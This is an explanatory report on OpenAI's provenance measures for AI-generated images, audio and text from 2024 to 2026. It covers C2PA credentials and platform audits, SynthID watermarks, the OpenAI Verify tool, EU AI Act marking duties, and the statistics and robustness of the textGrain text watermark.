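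In 2025, AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, looked at AI images that other people had already posted. It found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results and on 23% of the AI content on Instagram, or about three of only 13 posts. Unlike Indicator's test posts, some of this content may have come from tools that never added credentials.

### Where the credentials fail

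A missing label can have three quite different causes, and the audits often can't tell them apart from the outside.

Sometimes the AI generator adds no credentials. Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding them to images and videos from its meta.ai site, even though it sat on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, Meta used a simpler metadata field instead. Instagram recognised some of those images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The developer version of Sora also added no credentials. Only the company that runs the generator can fix this, and OpenAI has largely done so for its current image models.

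In other cases the generator adds credentials and the platform strips them, as all eight platforms did in the Washington Post's test. A platform could still label the picture by reading the credentials at upload and adding its own label before discarding the manifest. That would serve most viewers well, and they might prefer it to a technical record they have to open. But the label stays on the platform, so if someone downloads the picture and sends it to a journalist, the journalist has neither the label nor the manifest.

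A platform may also read the credentials and show its users nothing, which is the hardest failure to excuse because the platform already has the information. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally. He expected more of them to display it in the coming months, and the March results suggest he was partly right. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

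OpenAI was right that the value of its credentials would depend on other companies, and there has been some progress. But more than two years after OpenAI began adding them, even the best platforms in Indicator's second audit missed a third of the AI content. These were also easy cases, since Indicator did not hide where the material came from and used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output.

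### People who choose other tools

Better labelling would still not stop someone from choosing a generator that adds no credentials. In May 2024 Platformer noted that most media on social platforms probably came from tools without them. Since then, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have become a good alternative to commercial ones. Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025 and describe capable open models for both images and video. A developer cannot make people keep a marking step in software they run on their own computers. People already use such software to make some of the worst content. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

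The objection is a strong reason to doubt that credentials will catch determined deceivers, but a weaker reason for OpenAI not to add them. Many misleading pictures start as jokes or illustrations that somebody else later reposts as news, and the people who made them had no reason to avoid ChatGPT. Credentials could help in those cases if platforms preserved or displayed them.

Credentials might also work against deceivers if genuine photographs carried them. Camera makers and news organisations already use the standard this way. If nearly all real news photographs had trusted manifests, a picture without one would deserve more suspicion, whichever model had made it. Platformer compared the idea to passport control and suggested that social networks might one day refuse to promote posts without credentials.

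OpenAI hoped for more or less this when it predicted that people would come to expect the metadata. But a missing manifest would then count as evidence against a picture, even though the audits show that manifests usually go missing for innocent reasons. The World Privacy Forum has warned that missing C2PA metadata can already count against content when people use the standard to judge trustworthiness. A passport system would hurt people with older phones and people who remove metadata from their photographs to protect themselves.

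## Watermarks, a public checking tool and EU rules, 2025 to 2026

### Full marks in 2025

In February 2025, before an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI published a progress report on the commitments it made at Bletchley and at a later summit in Seoul. The report listed its provenance measures as C2PA metadata on DALL·E 3 images and Sora videos, an audio watermark in Voice Engine (a custom voice model still in research preview), and outside testing of its image detection tools. It gave no results for any of these, such as how often the audio watermark survived editing or what the testers found.

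OpenAI's work up to the end of 2024 nevertheless earned it a perfect score for provenance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which rated 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight White House commitments. OpenAI met all four provenance indicators: marking audio, marking visual content, developing a tool or API to recognise its own output, and working with industry on a common framework. It also had the highest overall score, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%).

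The score is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves and tested no products. When a commitment was vague, they gave the point for constructive steps that met a minimum standard. At the time, OpenAI's audio watermark covered one voice model in limited preview, and only approved testers could use its image detector. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks on provenance, many because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 83.9%.

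### The changes of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI released a preview of a public checking tool, OpenAI Verify, and began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It also announced that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product", which it said would give platforms a trusted way to read its metadata and pass it on. Conformance doesn't require platforms to do either, so the watermark probably matters more for pictures on social networks.

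SynthID uses two neural networks. An encoder adds the watermark after the image model has finished a picture, and a detector looks for it. Google has not released the official detection code for images, so outsiders have to rely on checks that the companies run.

OpenAI expects the watermark to survive changes such as screenshots better than metadata does. But it warns on its help page that compression, cropping, noise and format conversion can weaken the signal. It gave no detection rate or false positive rate for images with either statement, although it had published both for the 2024 classifier.

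The watermark also carries less information than a manifest, because it has to be invisible and survive alterations to the image. OpenAI's version indicates little more than that OpenAI encoded the image. OpenAI therefore presents the two as complementary, with metadata providing detail and the watermark serving as a backup if the metadata is lost.

There isn't much independent evidence of how reliable SynthID is. The forensic study of images from X, mentioned earlier, found no false flags on non-AI pictures. But people can remove or forge watermarks as well as metadata. *MarkNull* (2026) tested removal attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and found that SynthID withstood one kind but failed badly against more advanced ones. The sample was small, and because the test used Google's generator and checking service, OpenAI's version might do better or worse.

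### What a check can show

If the editor uploads the picture of the flooded station to OpenAI Verify, the tool looks for a trusted C2PA manifest from OpenAI and for OpenAI's SynthID watermark. It may find both, only one of them, or neither.

| OpenAI manifest | OpenAI watermark | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The file is much as OpenAI's tools exported it |
| Yes | No | The picture predates the watermark, or came from a product without it |
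| No | Yes | Someone took a screenshot, or a platform stripped the metadata |
| No | No | Unknown |

Any of the first three results indicates that the picture came from OpenAI's tools or passed through them. A match, like a manifest alone, doesn't show that the picture is true, and OpenAI adds that a match doesn't identify who made the picture or why.

OpenAI designed the tool to give no conclusion for the fourth result. The picture could be a real photograph, an OpenAI image that never carried the signals, or one that lost its metadata on upload and its watermark in later editing.

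A picture that produces no match could also come from another company's generator. OpenAI built the tool to find only its own signals, so a picture from Google's Imagen could carry a valid SynthID watermark and still produce no match. The editor would have to check it again with Google's service. At launch OpenAI said it hoped to support checks across companies in the following months, but in August its help page still said the tool covered only OpenAI content.

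### Audio, video and visible marks

On 31 July OpenAI extended SynthID to "supported" audio from ChatGPT and its API, and the public tool began to accept audio files. OpenAI also opened a checking API so that newsrooms and platforms could build the check into their own software instead of uploading files by hand. Audio gets the watermark, which listeners can't hear, but not C2PA metadata. The tool may miss the watermark in clips that are very short or heavily altered.

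This could go further than the White House commitment, which exempted the default voices of AI assistants. But OpenAI didn't say whether ChatGPT's ordinary spoken replies count as supported audio.

The August list doesn't include video. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that it has discontinued Sora, its video generator. If so, Sora's visible watermarks presumably ended with it. Clips downloaded earlier may still carry a visible mark or C2PA metadata. OpenAI Verify doesn't check video, so reading that metadata requires a general C2PA checker.

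Users now choose whether an image carries a visible watermark. OpenAI suggests that those who want one add "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image" to their request. This helps illustrators who want to be open about using AI, but people who mean to deceive won't ask for it.

### Marking becomes a legal duty in the EU

By then OpenAI faced legal requirements as well as its own voluntary promises. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, so that software can detect them as AI-generated. The marks must be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market appear to have had until 2 December to comply.

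On 10 June the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies meet these rules. The code is voluntary, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. One part covers how companies that provide generative AI mark the content it produces. The other covers how organisations that use it visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text about matters of public interest.

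OpenAI backed the code the next day. Its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) praised the code's ambition but asked for it to stay "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, said the company was working to extend its marks to text but gave no date. It linked this work to OpenAI's commitments under the code.

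### Why OpenAI had held back on text

The October 2023 pledge did not cover text. OpenAI had already built a text watermark and chosen not to release it. The company confirmed this in August 2024, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Decoder (2024).

OpenAI said it had put images, audio and video first because people widely considered them riskier. It said its text watermark was highly accurate and held up when someone paraphrased parts of a passage. But translating the text or having another AI model reword it could defeat the watermark, so OpenAI thought it would be trivial for bad actors to get around.

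OpenAI also worried about people who use ChatGPT for good reasons. Someone writing in a second language might work out an argument alone and ask ChatGPT only to fix the English. The final text would still contain the watermark, and a reader might take it as a sign of cheating. As with images, even a low false positive rate would produce many false flags across large amounts of text. OpenAI was considering signed metadata for text instead, which it said would produce no false positives.

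All of these problems remained in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and presented the company's plan to use them as a response to the AI Act.

### The October 2026 plan

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, describes a plan OpenAI announced on 5 October. Over the following weeks, OpenAI would add an invisible watermark to text that ChatGPT and Codex write for eligible users in the EU, on both free and paid plans. Watermarking would not be the default elsewhere. For API customers in any country, it would be off unless they switched it on, which they could do for certain models.

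Anthropic went further, according to InfoQ (2026), by applying its own text watermark across its website, API, coding tool and the cloud services that resell its models. Google has built its SynthID watermark into Gemini and released the text version as open source.

OpenAI calls its method textGrain. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how the method influences the choice of token. At each position, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into groups and give each group a random-looking score. It then favours tokens from groups with high scores.

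The watermark's influence is limited in two ways. Averaged over the random draws, every token keeps the probability the model gave it, so the watermark doesn't favour particular words overall. An "entropy budget" also caps the key's influence at a fraction of the model's uncertainty about the next token. When the model is almost certain what comes next, as it often is in the middle of an equation, the key can hardly affect the choice and leaves hardly any signal.

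The detector uses the key to recompute the scores for a passage, then converts each token's score to a number Y between 0 and 1. In text without the watermark, every value of Y is equally likely. The detector adds up −log(1 − Y) over the passage. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text, so the total for 200 tokens should be about 200, and it would exceed 234 by chance only about 1% of the time. Watermarked text contains more high scores, so its total tends to be larger.

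By the same arithmetic, a watermark is easier to detect in a long passage. With 400 tokens, the 1% threshold is about 448, so the watermark has to raise the average term by only 12%, compared with 17% for 200 tokens.

### How well it works

OpenAI's results follow that pattern. Rijo reports that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

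That last drop looks surprisingly steep, since three quarters of the words remained. A likely reason is that the scores at each position depend on the text before it, so changing one word also spoils the scores for some later words. If the scores depended on the previous four words, for example, and the changes were scattered at random, only about 24% of positions would keep their signal.

Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 passages, 100 of them watermarked. At the 80% detection rate, the detector would find 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag about nine of the others, so about nine in ten flags would be right. At the 17% rate, it would find only 17 of the 100 and still wrongly flag about nine others, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

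OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID for text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that Gumbel-max, an older method, can remain detectable under conditions where textGrain in its basic form does not. They considered a text of n tokens in which the share of tokens that still carry the signal shrinks like n^(−p), and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. For basic textGrain, no detector can work reliably on very long texts if p + q is more than 1/2. For Gumbel-max, the limit is 2p + q = 1. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, a detector could find a Gumbel-max watermark but not a textGrain one.

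When q is zero, both limits are p = 1/2, so textGrain's disadvantage is confined to predictable text. In return, textGrain leaves some randomness in the choice of the next token, while with Gumbel-max the key completely determines it, so people who enter the same prompt tend to get the same answer. But the weakness may be avoidable, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a toy method that preserves as much randomness and is still detectable in some cases where textGrain isn't. They also designed a detector that, for a fixed amount of editing, misses fewer watermarks than OpenAI's proposed detector as texts get longer. OpenAI could presumably adopt something like it without changing the watermark. These results are about very long texts, though, and may not mean much for a 150-word email.

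### Who can check text, and whether OpenAI met the deadline

Unlike the image and audio tool, the text detector is closed to the public. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access, and OpenAI decides case by case. Rijo reports that OpenAI gave "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for the restriction. The detector shows only whether the watermark is present, and does not identify the user or reveal the conversation.

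I think this is the right decision for now. If teachers could run the detector, a 1% false positive rate would mean about one wrongly flagged essay for every 100 that students wrote themselves, and a student who reworded enough of ChatGPT's answer would probably go undetected. The restriction also partly addresses OpenAI's earlier concern about people writing in a second language. But ordinary readers in the EU can't check text for the mark, and regulators may have to decide whether such a mark counts as detectable under the Act. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which might eventually widen access.

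OpenAI announced the plan just over eight weeks before the 2 December deadline. A limited news search in early December found no report published after mid-October on whether the watermark was live in ChatGPT and Codex across the EU, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.
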